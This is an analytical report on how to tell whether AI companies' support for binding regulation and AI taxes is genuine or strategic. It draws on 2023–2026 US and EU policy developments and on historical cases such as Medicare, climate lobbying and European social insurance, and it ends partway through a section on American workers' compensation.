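# When AI companies genuinely support binding regulation and redistribution

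## Why companies sometimes ask to be regulated or taxed

Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI models have asked governments to regulate them, and some have also proposed taxes on their own industry or public shareholdings in it. Businesses more often resist both regulation and taxes, because rules limit what they can sell and taxes reduce what they earn. Historians and political scientists have long argued over the exceptions, mostly using older cases such as pensions and food inspection.

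In mid-2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and for a legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, a plan that Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* compared to the New Deal. But in August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws and the candidates who favour them. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to committees of its own. This contrast makes a public statement of support weak evidence of sincerity by itself, though it doesn't prove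 bad faith, since a company can want one law and pay to stop another.

### Regulation, preemption and redistribution

Binding regulation means legal duties backed by penalties or by an official power to stop an activity. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can abandon without breaking any AI law, although it may face penalties under consumer law for misleading the public.

Some binding laws burden AI developers much more than others. A transparency law requires a developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents. It may include fines for hiding an accident, but it doesn't let officials keep a model off the market. Other laws let a regulator block a model's release, much as a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine. Publishing a plan takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment, whereas a blocked release can cost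 a company the return on a model it has spent years and billions of dollars developing.

Most of these laws define their targets by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve the main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10^26 by May 2026, with around fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are rough because developers seldom publish their training compute.

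Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, while a ceiling prevents them from doing so. Companies that want one national rule often want a ceiling, and a weak ceiling can leave them with fewer duties than they had before Congress acted.

Redistribution covers taxes, transfers and public ownership that move income or wealth from AI companies and their owners to others. A compute tax applies to the computing power used to train or run a model. A token tax applies to a model's output, measured in tokens (the units of text it produces) or in the revenue from them. A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for the state and pays the returns to citizens or into the budget. One argument for such measures is that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali,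 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), so if income shifted from wages to capital, the tax base could shrink even as the economy grew.

### The calls of 2023 and the promises that followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. In July Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the same subcommittee. Critics replied that licences would shut out smaller rivals. Three years later, Axios expected critics to make the same charge against Amodei's proposals.

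Congress did not pass a licensing law. Instead, in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and develop ways to mark AI-made content. The Seoul AI summit in May 2024 produced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed, according to CSIS. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would not accept and what they would do if a model posed those risks.

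AI companies have kept these promises unevenly. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose tracker is among the assessments CSIS collects, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both groups want tougher rules and may grade harshly, but it is fairly easy to check whether a company has published a document it promised. A company that keeps its promises when its rivals do not has a reason to want those rivals bound by law.

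### The companies and the other parties

The six developers that appear throughout the debate differ enough in income and ownership that the same law can cost one much more than another.

| Company and main AI product | Main sources of income | Ownership and control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Fees from businesses and programmers; subscriptions | A public benefit corporation, whose charter sets a social purpose beside profit. Amazon and Google are investors. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors |
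| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Subscriptions; fees from businesses and programmers; some advertising | A non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. Microsoft held about 27% after a reorganisation in October 2025 |
| Google (Gemini) | Search advertising; cloud computing | Part of Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | A listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
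| Microsoft (Copilot) | Business software; cloud computing | A listed company with no controlling shareholder |
| xAI (Grok) | Subscriptions; advertising on the social network X | Part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls |

According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable as of October 2026 and paid no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earned large profits and, together with Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A higher tax on profits would therefore cost the first three developers nothing for now, but a tax on revenue, tokens or shares would apply to them immediately. When one of them endorses "taxing AI", what would be taxed matters more than the endorsement itself.

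Who controls a company also matters. Musk or Zuckerberg can set a company's political position almost alone, and the formal structures of Anthropic and OpenAI at least allow directors to put a stated mission ahead of returns. The structure alone doesn't show whether directors do so when a law would be costly, so that has to be judged from evidence.

Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many young companies and tend to oppose rules that would raise the cost of starting one. Safety campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute and the youth-led group Encode, press for laws against catastrophic risks and have helped promote several state bills. Unions care more about jobs and pay. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers as endorsers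 of the bill, which would make AI companies pay for help to workers.

State legislators have written nearly all the binding American law on frontier models. The best known is Scott Wiener, a California state senator who introduced a bill that failed in 2024 and another that passed in 2025. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on a national safety standard. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have led the push for taxes and public ownership. President Donald Trump's administration has mostly opposed state regulation.

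### From 2023 to December 2026

- May to July 2023: Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency, and seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- October and November 2023: President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduces the 10^26 threshold, and Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May and June 2024: companies sign the Seoul commitments, and the European Union enacts its AI Act.
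- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.
- January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September and December 2025: California adopts S.B. 53 on 29 September and New York the RAISE Act on 19 December, by the dates in IAPP's *The new frontier*. Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
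- April 2026: Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws, and OpenAI publishes its proposals on taxes and a wealth fund.
- June 2026: Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes.
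- July 2026: Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act, a national framework with independent audits and incident reporting.
- September 2026: senators circulate a draft with a power to block unsafe models, and two bills to tax AI use appear in the same month.
- October 2026: a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaks and puts the company on the defensive, as Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported.
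- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress and will take control in January, a result that Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks could bring a federal standard.

By early December 2026, three American states had enacted laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Only Illinois made outside audits compulsory, and none of the three states requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, and it allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

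The US government has no comparable AI statute, but it has used export controls as a substitute. On 12 June 2026 it used this national security power over what may go to foreigners to cut off non-citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models. A federal law written for AI is still pending. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would add a duty of care and override state AI laws. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced.

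No tax aimed specifically at AI computing appears to be in force in the United States. Kelly's bill, the closest proposal, would finance a federal trust fund for workers. It would charge for "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, a choice that Leahey (2026) called odd. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill, which would place an excise tax on tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care work. The closest existing tax is Chicago's tax on leased property, which also covers cloud software and infrastructure and rose from 11% to 15% in January 2026 (EY, 2026). Illinois Policy's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*, a campaign piece against the increase, lists ChatGPT among the affected services. But the tax applies to all kinds of cloud services and is charged on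 what Chicago customers pay, so a developer can train a model of any size without owing the city anything.

### Four explanations, and what lawmakers do with them

Interest alignment occurs when a law leaves a company better off than no law would, without harming the law's public purpose. In strategic accommodation, a company supports a law it dislikes to avoid one it dislikes more. A cross-class alliance joins some employers with workers' organisations, usually against other employers. This report also uses the term for AI companies that side with campaigners. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends a law or a regulator away from the public interest and towards its own.

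Several of these explanations can apply to one company at once. In January 2026, Amodei urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios). This is almost explicitly an argument for accommodation. But he called it a pragmatic argument, and he may have thought his audience would not listen to any other kind, so it leaves open what he would favour without the threat of a backlash.

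Lawmakers cannot ignore the companies' advice, because few others know how frontier models are built and tested. CSIS found that a handful of firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave input on all the frameworks it compared, and that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Lawmakers may have sensibly learned from industry practice, or the industry may have captured the process, and the pattern fits both explanations about equally well. If a company backs a bill only to avoid a stricter one, legislators may lose its support as soon as that threat fades. But if they treat every endorsement as a trick, they may turn away a useful ally. Companies' objections need the same scrutiny as their endorsements. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside audits from their bills amid industry opposition, and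 Illinois then enacted a law that requires them.

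## What makes a company's support genuine

Companies choose their public positions partly for their effect, so a company's stated position on a law can differ from what it prefers. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call the difficulty of telling the two apart the problem of preferences. An employer that wants public pensions could endorse a pension bill in the same words as an employer that expects some pension law to pass and thinks this one would harm it least.

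### Preferences and positions

Suppose a legislature is considering a law, L, and that a stricter law, W, may pass if L fails. Set the value to the company of having no law at 0, and write u(L) and u(W) for the value of living under each law, counting everything its decision-makers care about. Let p be the chance that W passes if L fails. The failure of L is then worth p × u(W) to the company, since the other possible outcome, no law, is worth nothing either way. The company has reason to back L when

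u(L) > p × u(W)

but its support is genuine only when

u(L) > 0.

A company with u(L) = −20 and u(W) = −100 opposes L when p is 0.1, because its expected utility is −20 if L passes and −10 if L fails. At p = 0.2 it is indifferent, and above that it backs the law. At p = 0.5 it is 30 better off with L than without it, and it might well testify in favour, lend its lawyers to the drafters and lobby hard for votes. This support still isn't genuine, because the company would drop it if the chance of W fell below 0.2. A company that valued L at +5 and also disliked W would back L even if p were zero.

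The same reasoning can hide a genuine preference. If a company values L at 5 and W at 30, and thinks W has an even chance, it does better to oppose L and hold out for W, even though it prefers L to nothing. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) gives the example of liberal Democrats who threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, unless it included a public insurance option. Broockman also describes two motives that the inequality leaves out. Some groups support a bill or a politician to get access to the negotiations, which is why American political action committees give more to whichever party controls Congress. Others accept more than they want now to shape what voters will demand later.

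A company's support for a law has to be judged against having no binding law on the subject. A company that prefers a weak federal ceiling to existing state laws genuinely supports the federal law only if it would also want that law in a country with no other laws on the subject.

This baseline is easy to overlook because most political fights are over a narrow range of options. If Congress picks the milder of two bills that a company dislikes, anyone who looks only at that vote will count the company as the winner. Hacker and Pierson think it is more important to ask why Congress was choosing only between bills the company disliked.

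### Business and Medicare

Broockman's own case is Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65, which became law on 30 July 1965. He used the papers of politicians and of the two leading business associations in Washington, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as the minutes of a closed committee session and recordings of President Lyndon Johnson's phone calls.

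Until November 1964 both the Chamber and the NAM opposed Medicare in any form. It would have meant a large tax increase, much of it on business profits, and the NAM kept its members' comments on Medicare in a file labelled "Taxation". In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the Chamber told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine", and the NAM advised the federal government to leave the field to private insurance and local aid. The associations said most older people already had health insurance, but only 38% had any kind. As late as September 1964 the NAM was instructing its field staff to have manufacturers contact every member of the House.

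Two months later the Democrats won a landslide. Sixty-nine new Democrats entered the House, and the party's advantage on the Ways and Means Committee, which handled the bill, grew from 15–10 to 17–8. On 24 November the NAM told a meeting of company leaders that it could rely on only two committee members to oppose Medicare. It urged the leaders to back an alternative from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, for voluntary federal insurance, so that they could "at least" argue for separate financing if Medicare proved inevitable. The NAM also removed a sentence from its platform that gave the federal government "no place" in old-age provision, and accepted a "basic" federal role instead.

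The Chamber changed course too. In May 1965 Schlotterbeck told Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital care, and he recommended higher cash benefits instead of a medical programme. Meanwhile the NAM was telling its members not to take "an attitude of surrender" and was still arguing in pamphlets that Medicare was unnecessary.

A historian could easily mistake a preference between two bills for support for either. In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the NAM, wrote to Byrnes that five features of his plan could be "strongly supported by industry". They included voluntary membership, financing separate from Social Security and administration by companies instead of the government. The political scientist Peter Swenson read the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted towards public health insurance. Broockman replied that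 all five points compare Byrnes's plan with Johnson's bill, not with having no programme, so they don't show that industry wanted one.

Byrnes explained his reasons more fully. He had spent years arguing that a federal programme was unnecessary, but after the election he wrote to fellow Republicans that "Opposition to Medicare is not enough". He later recalled that there were clearly enough votes to pass some programme. The tactic backfired badly when Wilbur Mills, the committee's Democratic chairman, combined Byrnes's plan with Johnson's hospital insurance and with aid for the poor based on a proposal from the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby. One person present remembered Byrnes sitting with his mouth open. The association had spent more than $900,000 on advertising that Johnson's bill was inadequate, and the combined bill was much larger than Johnson's.

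Support that arrives just before a law passes is poor evidence that a company wants one. As p approaches 1, the condition for backing L becomes u(L) > u(W), which any company that considers L the lesser evil will meet, even if it would prefer no law. Every theory of business influence therefore predicts much the same statements from business after November 1964. The theories differ in what they predict for a few months earlier, when the business associations could still hope for no law. At that time, the associations were trying to stop it. Medicare is an unusually clear case because nothing in the economy changed suddenly between 1964 and 1965. The Social Security Act of 1935 is harder to interpret because the Depression changed employers' interests and their political power at the same time.

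Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, rejected this account. He argued that business was deeply divided over Medicare, that many large corporations supported moderate reform, and that their support was "genuine, not strategic". Some had an obvious reason to support it, because they had promised health insurance to their retired workers and could pass part of the bill to the government. Swenson's sources include a 1964 paper from the car workers' union on what the three big carmakers stood to save. In his view the NAM and the Chamber were poor guides to what such companies thought.

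Broockman had described the NAM's January 1965 survey of its members as showing almost unanimous opposition to Medicare. Swenson (2019), in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange*, pointed out that the NAM reported 36% against and left out the share in favour, which he thought might have been as high as a third. He also observed that Byrnes's bill covered drugs, outpatient care and nursing homes, none of which was in the Democrats' bill. Even if Byrnes's plan was more generous, employers could still have seen it as the lesser evil, because the Democrats' bill relied on a compulsory payroll tax, which Feary's letter praised Byrnes for avoiding.

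Swenson had noted that 37 state manufacturers' associations signed a joint statement in 1965 that did not object to Medicare's core. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, Broockman (2019) responded by pointing to another change of tone, as one of those associations, from Illinois, had called the programme "socialistic legislation" a year before. Byrnes recalled General Motors thinking that "maybe" it might come out better in the long run. Broockman suspected that even this was tactical, since the company may have wanted Byrnes to save his energy for bills it feared more.

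Broockman is more convincing about the associations. Their 1965 statements can't show that they wanted Medicare, because their 1964 statements were so different and only the election had come between. But he doesn't establish what General Motors wanted, and on that question Swenson's figures on retirement costs are better evidence than a trade association's pamphlets. The historian Christy Ford Chapin sided with Swenson in *Business Interests and the Shape of the U.S. Welfare State* (2019), welcoming his article as a correction to the view that capitalists always fight reformers. On either view, we learn what a business prefers by comparing what it says and does under different political conditions.

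### Six tests

**Timing relative to a threat.** Support is most informative if it comes when a stricter law is unlikely. An observer can judge this by finding the company's earliest statement on the subject and checking what other laws might have passed at the time. A sudden change of position after an election or a scandal, with no change in the company's business, suggests that the company is yielding to political pressure. Early support is less suspect, although a company may start preparing for a strict law years before anyone introduces one.

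A law that costs a company money can still benefit it if it costs competitors more. *Enemy of my enemy*, a study of companies and climate rules, argues that competition for market share leads some firms to support such rules to burden their domestic competitors. During the American debate over a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions and trade permits, the aluminium producer Alcoa had long advocated climate policy, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* similarly reports that high emitters are more likely to lobby against climate policy, while companies committed to green innovation tend to support it.

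If a law would give a company an advantage over its rivals, it is more believable that u(L) is above zero and that the company's support is genuine. That doesn't make the company public-spirited, and the law may still be bad for customers or new entrants. If a company supports a law that would cost it more than its rivals, its leaders either care about the law's purpose or fear something worse. Scholars disagree about how often fear is the reason. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, complained that the debate over the failed climate legislation had neglected companies' preferences and likely tactics. Swenson counts him among those who too readily dismiss business support as strategic.

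**Detail of the proposal.** A call for "sensible regulation" commits a company to very little, because it can later say that any particular bill isn't sensible. A proposal that names the companies covered, the duties, the penalties and the enforcing agency gives others specific commitments to hold the company to. But detail is weak evidence that the company wants the law. One older way to find out who wanted a law was to see who proposed it first, and Broockman points out that this fails for Medicare, because opponents of public health insurance were the first to propose Byrnes's plan, the aid programme for the poor and an earlier state-based scheme. A detailed alternative can draw votes from a stronger bill, as the Chamber's plan for cash benefits would have done. Detail is stronger evidence if it includes duties that the company doesn't already meet.

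**Consistency between public and private lobbying.** A company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for amendments that would make it ineffective. Mills similarly adjusted his message to his audience. In the autumn of 1964 he told groups of older people that the aged needed health benefits, but he barely mentioned Medicare to chambers of commerce in Arkansas. He took no credit for it with them even after it passed, which suggests he didn't expect businessmen to thank him.

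Private documents can be insincere too, since a letter to a legislator is also an attempt to influence him. Records that a company makes for its own use are better evidence. Swenson became confident that Swedish employers had accepted their country's welfare state only after their confederation opened its whole archive to him, including confidential minutes and a former chief executive's diaries. Outsiders rarely see such records while a company is still fighting over the law in question.

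A company's spending is harder to explain away than its speeches, but an observer has to count all of it, including spending through trade associations. During the debate on the Affordable Care Act, American health insurers paid for the Chamber of Commerce's advertisements against the bill, after their associations had publicly accepted some of its central ideas. Swenson interprets this as an attempt to force improvements rather than as simple duplicity: the insurers feared that a Senate draft had weak penalties for people who stayed uninsured and too little subsidy for those on low incomes. A company may therefore fund opposition to a bill even if it would prefer the bill to no law at all. It helps to know whether the company stopped paying once it had the changes it asked for.

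Genuine support lasts after the threat of a stricter law has passed. A company that backed a law only to avoid a stricter one then has no reason to defend it. Support can also fade as rules tighten, as the European Union's carbon market shows, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018) argues that when a government tightens a policy gradually, business support may rise at first, then turn into opposition as the rules become more demanding.

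The market's free allowances are a current example. The EU gave them to industries that might otherwise have moved abroad, and it is now replacing them with a carbon levy on imports. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), those industries are pressing to keep the free allowances alongside the levy. The group campaigns for stricter climate policy, so its charge of hypocrisy deserves some caution. Still, one would expect companies that never preferred the full policy to want the levy's protection without paying for their allowances.

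A company's current acceptance of a law is good evidence of what it would do now, but poor evidence of what it wanted when the law passed. Hacker and Pierson list several reasons why businesses come to accept laws they once fought. They may see no chance of repeal, or they may have softened the law while officials were putting it into effect. Some reorganise around the law and then really do prefer it, and the companies it hurt most may have closed.

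### Costly signals

An action is a costly signal of genuine support when a company that wanted no law would lose too much by imitating it. A press release doesn't meet this standard because almost any company can afford one. Spending a large sum isn't enough either, since a company may gladly pay to get one law only to avoid an outcome it likes less.

The earlier inequality shows when a company's spending is evidence of genuine support. Suppose a lobbying campaign raises L's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign is then worth 0.1 × (u(L) − p × u(W)) to the company, before its cost and apart from any goodwill it earns. For a company that values L at −20 and W at −100, the campaign is worth 3 when p is 0.5 and −1 when p is 0.1. For a company that values L at +10 and W at −100, it is worth 6 when p is 0.5 and 2 when p is 0.1. If the campaign costs 1, both companies will pay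 for it when the threat is serious (p = 0.5), but only the genuine supporter will pay when the threat is remote (p = 0.1).

Some actions distinguish genuine support from accommodation even while a company faces the threat of strict regulation. Where states have passed strict laws or may soon do so, federal preemption would remove that threat, so an accommodating company should welcome it. A company would rarely spend money to defeat preemption unless it could accept the state laws.

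Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a company's support for binding regulation is genuine. The company endorses a weak law, which the observer would expect from 90% of genuine supporters and from 70% of the rest. The revised probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36.

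Now suppose that the company had instead paid to defeat preemption, an action the observer would expect from 50% of genuine supporters and 10% of others. Starting again from 0.3, the probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

These inputs are invented, and another observer could reasonably choose different ones. The result depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 5 for the payment and about 1.3 for the endorsement. Timing can change that ratio. If a strict law is so close that 90% of the insincere companies would endorse the weak one as well, the endorsement leaves the probability at 0.3. On the original figures, the probability would fall to about 0.19 for a company that had the chance to fight preemption and didn't. The drop is modest because half of the genuine supporters would also have stayed out, perhaps because they were short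 of money or sincerely preferred one national standard.

### Whose preference counts

A company's founder may want a law that its lobbyists are trying to weaken and its investors would like to block. The dispute over Medicare was partly about this kind of division, since Broockman's best evidence concerns associations and Swenson's concerns some of the companies those associations claimed to represent.

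The best predictor of what a company will do is the preference of whoever can make the final decision and expects to keep that power when the law takes effect. At Meta, that is Mark Zuckerberg. At a company with dispersed shareholders, a chief executive's enthusiasm is a weaker predictor, because the board can replace him and investors can press it to do so.

Lobbyists seldom make a company's final decisions, but their instructions are good evidence of what its leaders want, especially when those instructions conflict with a leader's speech. A lobbyist who works against the company's stated position for a week may be confused about it, but if this continues for a year, the leaders have either approved it or chosen not to find out.

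When an executive such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives his own money to a political committee, the gift shows what he wants but doesn't by itself commit the company. It is still evidence of the company's preference, and the more influence he has there, the stronger that evidence is. The same applies to a founder's private donations in favour of regulation, which observers should not credit to a company that spends its own money opposing regulation.

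Membership in a trade association is even weaker evidence. A company may join for reasons unrelated to the law at issue, and a large association will always take positions that some members dislike. But a member that pays substantial dues, sits on the board and never publicly dissents has at least decided that the disagreement isn't important enough to fight over.

### Conviction and interest

A leader acts from conviction when he would support a law for its public purpose even if it left the company worse off. Suppose a law would reduce the company's payoff by 20, and the leader who controls the company values the law's public benefit at 30. Then u(L) is +10, and the support is genuine by the definition used here. But that support depends on him, and if he leaves or loses a fight with the board, the company's position can suddenly fall to −20.

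Support that rests on commercial interest usually survives a change of leader, because a new chief executive will see the same advantage. It lasts as long as the market conditions that produced it. Legislators who want a dependable ally may therefore do better with a company that profits from a rule than with one whose founder believes in it. A founder who believes in the rule is more useful when it is costly to everyone in the industry, because no company will then support it out of commercial interest.

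In practice, it can be hard to separate a company's self-interest from its beliefs. Münnich (2011), in *Interest-Seeking as Sense-Making*, argues that a company's economic position never fully determines which policy it should want. Its managers have to predict a policy's effects, often with little evidence, and they rely on ideas about how the economy works. During the 1930s Depression, American employers could have sought relief through public works or price regulation. Münnich thinks some turned to unemployment insurance because ideas employers had come to respect in the 1920s made it look like a source of stability. He adds that even a company acting purely strategically needs such ideas, because it has to explain to itself and its followers why one second-best law is better than another.

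A leader's convictions can change what he takes the company's interest to be. An executive who believes that one serious accident would destroy public trust in his industry will see a safety law as good business, while a rival with the same products and customers may see it as a waste of money. An outsider can't fully separate belief from calculation in such a case. The clearest evidence of conviction is a company's support for a law that would cost it more than its rivals and gain it no customers, when it faces no stricter alternative. Such cases are rare, so it is usually safer to call a company's support genuine than selfless.

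### Whether motives matter if the law is good

A legislator might reply that he doesn't need to know whether a company's support is genuine, because a good law protects people whatever its supporters' motives, and a vote counts the same whether it was won through fear or belief. Medicare is an example. Byrnes proposed his plan for tactical reasons, and it became Part B of the programme, which still pays for older Americans' visits to the doctor. Legislators should judge a law by its text once that text is settled and only the final vote remains.

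The text of a bill usually isn't settled. A company that wants no law has a reason to weaken the bill whenever it can do so without reviving the stricter one. After enactment, it has the same reason to press regulators for narrow definitions and long delays. A genuine supporter may also ask for changes, but it doesn't want the law to fail. This difference matters more when more remains undecided. Hacker and Pierson point out that American laws are hard to repeal because so many institutions can block a change. Reluctant support may therefore be enough for a law with clear duties and secure funding. It is much less safe to rely on for a law that leaves the important thresholds to an agency or has to be renewed every few years.

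A company's motives also affect how much legislators should concede to it. If they think its support is genuine, they may conclude that the law could not pass without it and give up provisions to keep it. Johnson and Mills knew they had the votes. Mills told the president that the insurance companies would oppose whatever the committee did, and that he had excluded them entirely from covering people over 65. A company that supports a bill because it expects it to pass anyway has little to bargain with, and legislators who recognise this can keep the provisions it wants them to drop.

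## When a rule serves the company that must obey it

A company may want a binding law simply because it expects to earn more under that law. This counts as interest alignment only if the law also serves its public purpose. A safety law that raised developers' profits but left dangerous models on the market would not qualify, even if the developers sincerely wanted it.

A law can benefit the companies it binds in several ways. It can spread a risk that would be expensive for one company to carry alone. It can make rivals pay a cost that the company already pays, or would pay if they did too. It can replace unpredictable lawsuits with fixed payments, and it can keep the most careless company from damaging the whole industry's reputation. Companies can also benefit from rules outside insurance and safety. Swenson argued that Swedish exporters backed central wage bargaining because it stopped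 employers sheltered from foreign competition from outbidding them for workers.

### Which employers want social insurance

Mares (2003) argues in *The Sources of Business Interest in Social Insurance* that profit-seeking employers may support insurance for workers partly because it encourages and protects training. A worker who spends years learning a trade risks losing the benefit if he falls ill or loses his job, so he may decide not to learn it. Insurance that replaces much of his former wage makes the training less risky. It also lets him wait for another skilled job instead of taking the first work he can find, which protects what his employer spent on training him.

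Mares then compares insurance schemes by how much they redistribute risk and how much control they give employers. Risk redistribution is high when a scheme covers most of the population and when an employer's contributions don't depend on how often its own workers claim. Control is the say an employer has over contributions, benefits and eligibility. A company's private plan gives it the most control and no redistribution, while a tax-funded scheme for everyone does the reverse. Payroll-funded schemes that employers' associations help to run fall in between. An employer that wants more of one therefore has to accept less of the other.

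An employer's exposure to risk determines how much redistribution it wants. A dangerous industry gains from a broad pool with flat contributions, because safer industries then pay part of its costs. A safe industry would rather stay out or pay according to its own claims record.

A company's size and its workers' skills determine how much control it wants over an insurance scheme. Employers that help to run a scheme usually pay more of its cost. Large companies can pass more of this cost on to customers, and companies with skilled workers gain more from directing benefits to the people they most want to keep. Mares therefore expects large companies with skilled workers to favour insurance that they help to run, and small companies with unskilled workers to care mainly about how much they have to pay. She makes no firm prediction for large companies with unskilled workers or small ones with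 skilled workers, which face conflicting pressures.

She tested the theory on French and German employers in three periods. During the debates over accident insurance in the 1880s and 1890s, German steelmaking had 160 deaths per 100,000 workers and mining had 261, against 17 in agriculture. Iron and steel producers were the strongest supporters of compulsory insurance and wanted all industries to pay similar contributions. Cotton manufacturers in southern Germany complained that the bill overcharged them, and farm employers in both countries resisted joining. Employers split similarly over unemployment insurance in the 1920s, when German unemployment averaged 10.7% in metalworking and 0.3% in agriculture.

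After 1945, both countries were considering wider old-age insurance. Agriculture had an unusually old workforce because young people had moved to the cities, and farm employers who had fought the earlier schemes now asked to be included. Manufacturers tried to keep them out. The farm employers' reversal is the best evidence for the theory, because their position changed when their risk did.

The evidence on size and skills also fits, though less closely. Of 25 French chambers of commerce that represented small producers in the 1920s, 20 opposed social insurance because of its cost. The French metal and mining association, which represented large employers of skilled labour, wanted insurance organised around the individual company instead of the state. German cement and construction employers, whose companies were large but relied less on skilled labour, opposed compulsory unemployment insurance.

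Mares is more convincing on which scheme employers preferred than on whether they wanted one at all. Most of the statements she quotes were made after a government had already proposed a law, so a steelmaker that asked for flat contributions may have been choosing the lesser evil, as business did with Byrnes's plan for Medicare. *The Role of Business in the Development of the Welfare State*, which covers more than a century of German reforms, argues that employers backed social policy to contain worse outcomes, including labour unrest and more radical plans. That explanation fits the post-war farm employers poorly, because they asked to be included when they could have kept opposing it.

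### Workers' compensation in the United States

Before 1910 an injured American worker who wanted compensation usually had to prove that his employer had been negligent. The employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted a known danger or been careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Aldrich (2001), in *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, compared the treatment of fatal accidents to a lottery in which a few families won large sums and most got very little. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that families received an average of about half a year's earnings after a death at work.

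Employers' liability for workplace accidents then became less predictable. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (2000), Fishback and Kantor report that the number of states restricting employers' defences outside the railways rose from 7 in 1900 to 23 in 1911. State supreme courts heard 154 cases on non-railway workplace accidents in 1900 and 490 in 1911. After a series of rulings in Washington State, liability insurance for a new plant with every safety device rose from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll.

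In 1911 the National Association of Manufacturers, which later opposed Medicare, endorsed workers' compensation. Under the new laws, employers paid fixed benefits for nearly all work injuries, regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. Forty-three states had adopted such laws by 1921.

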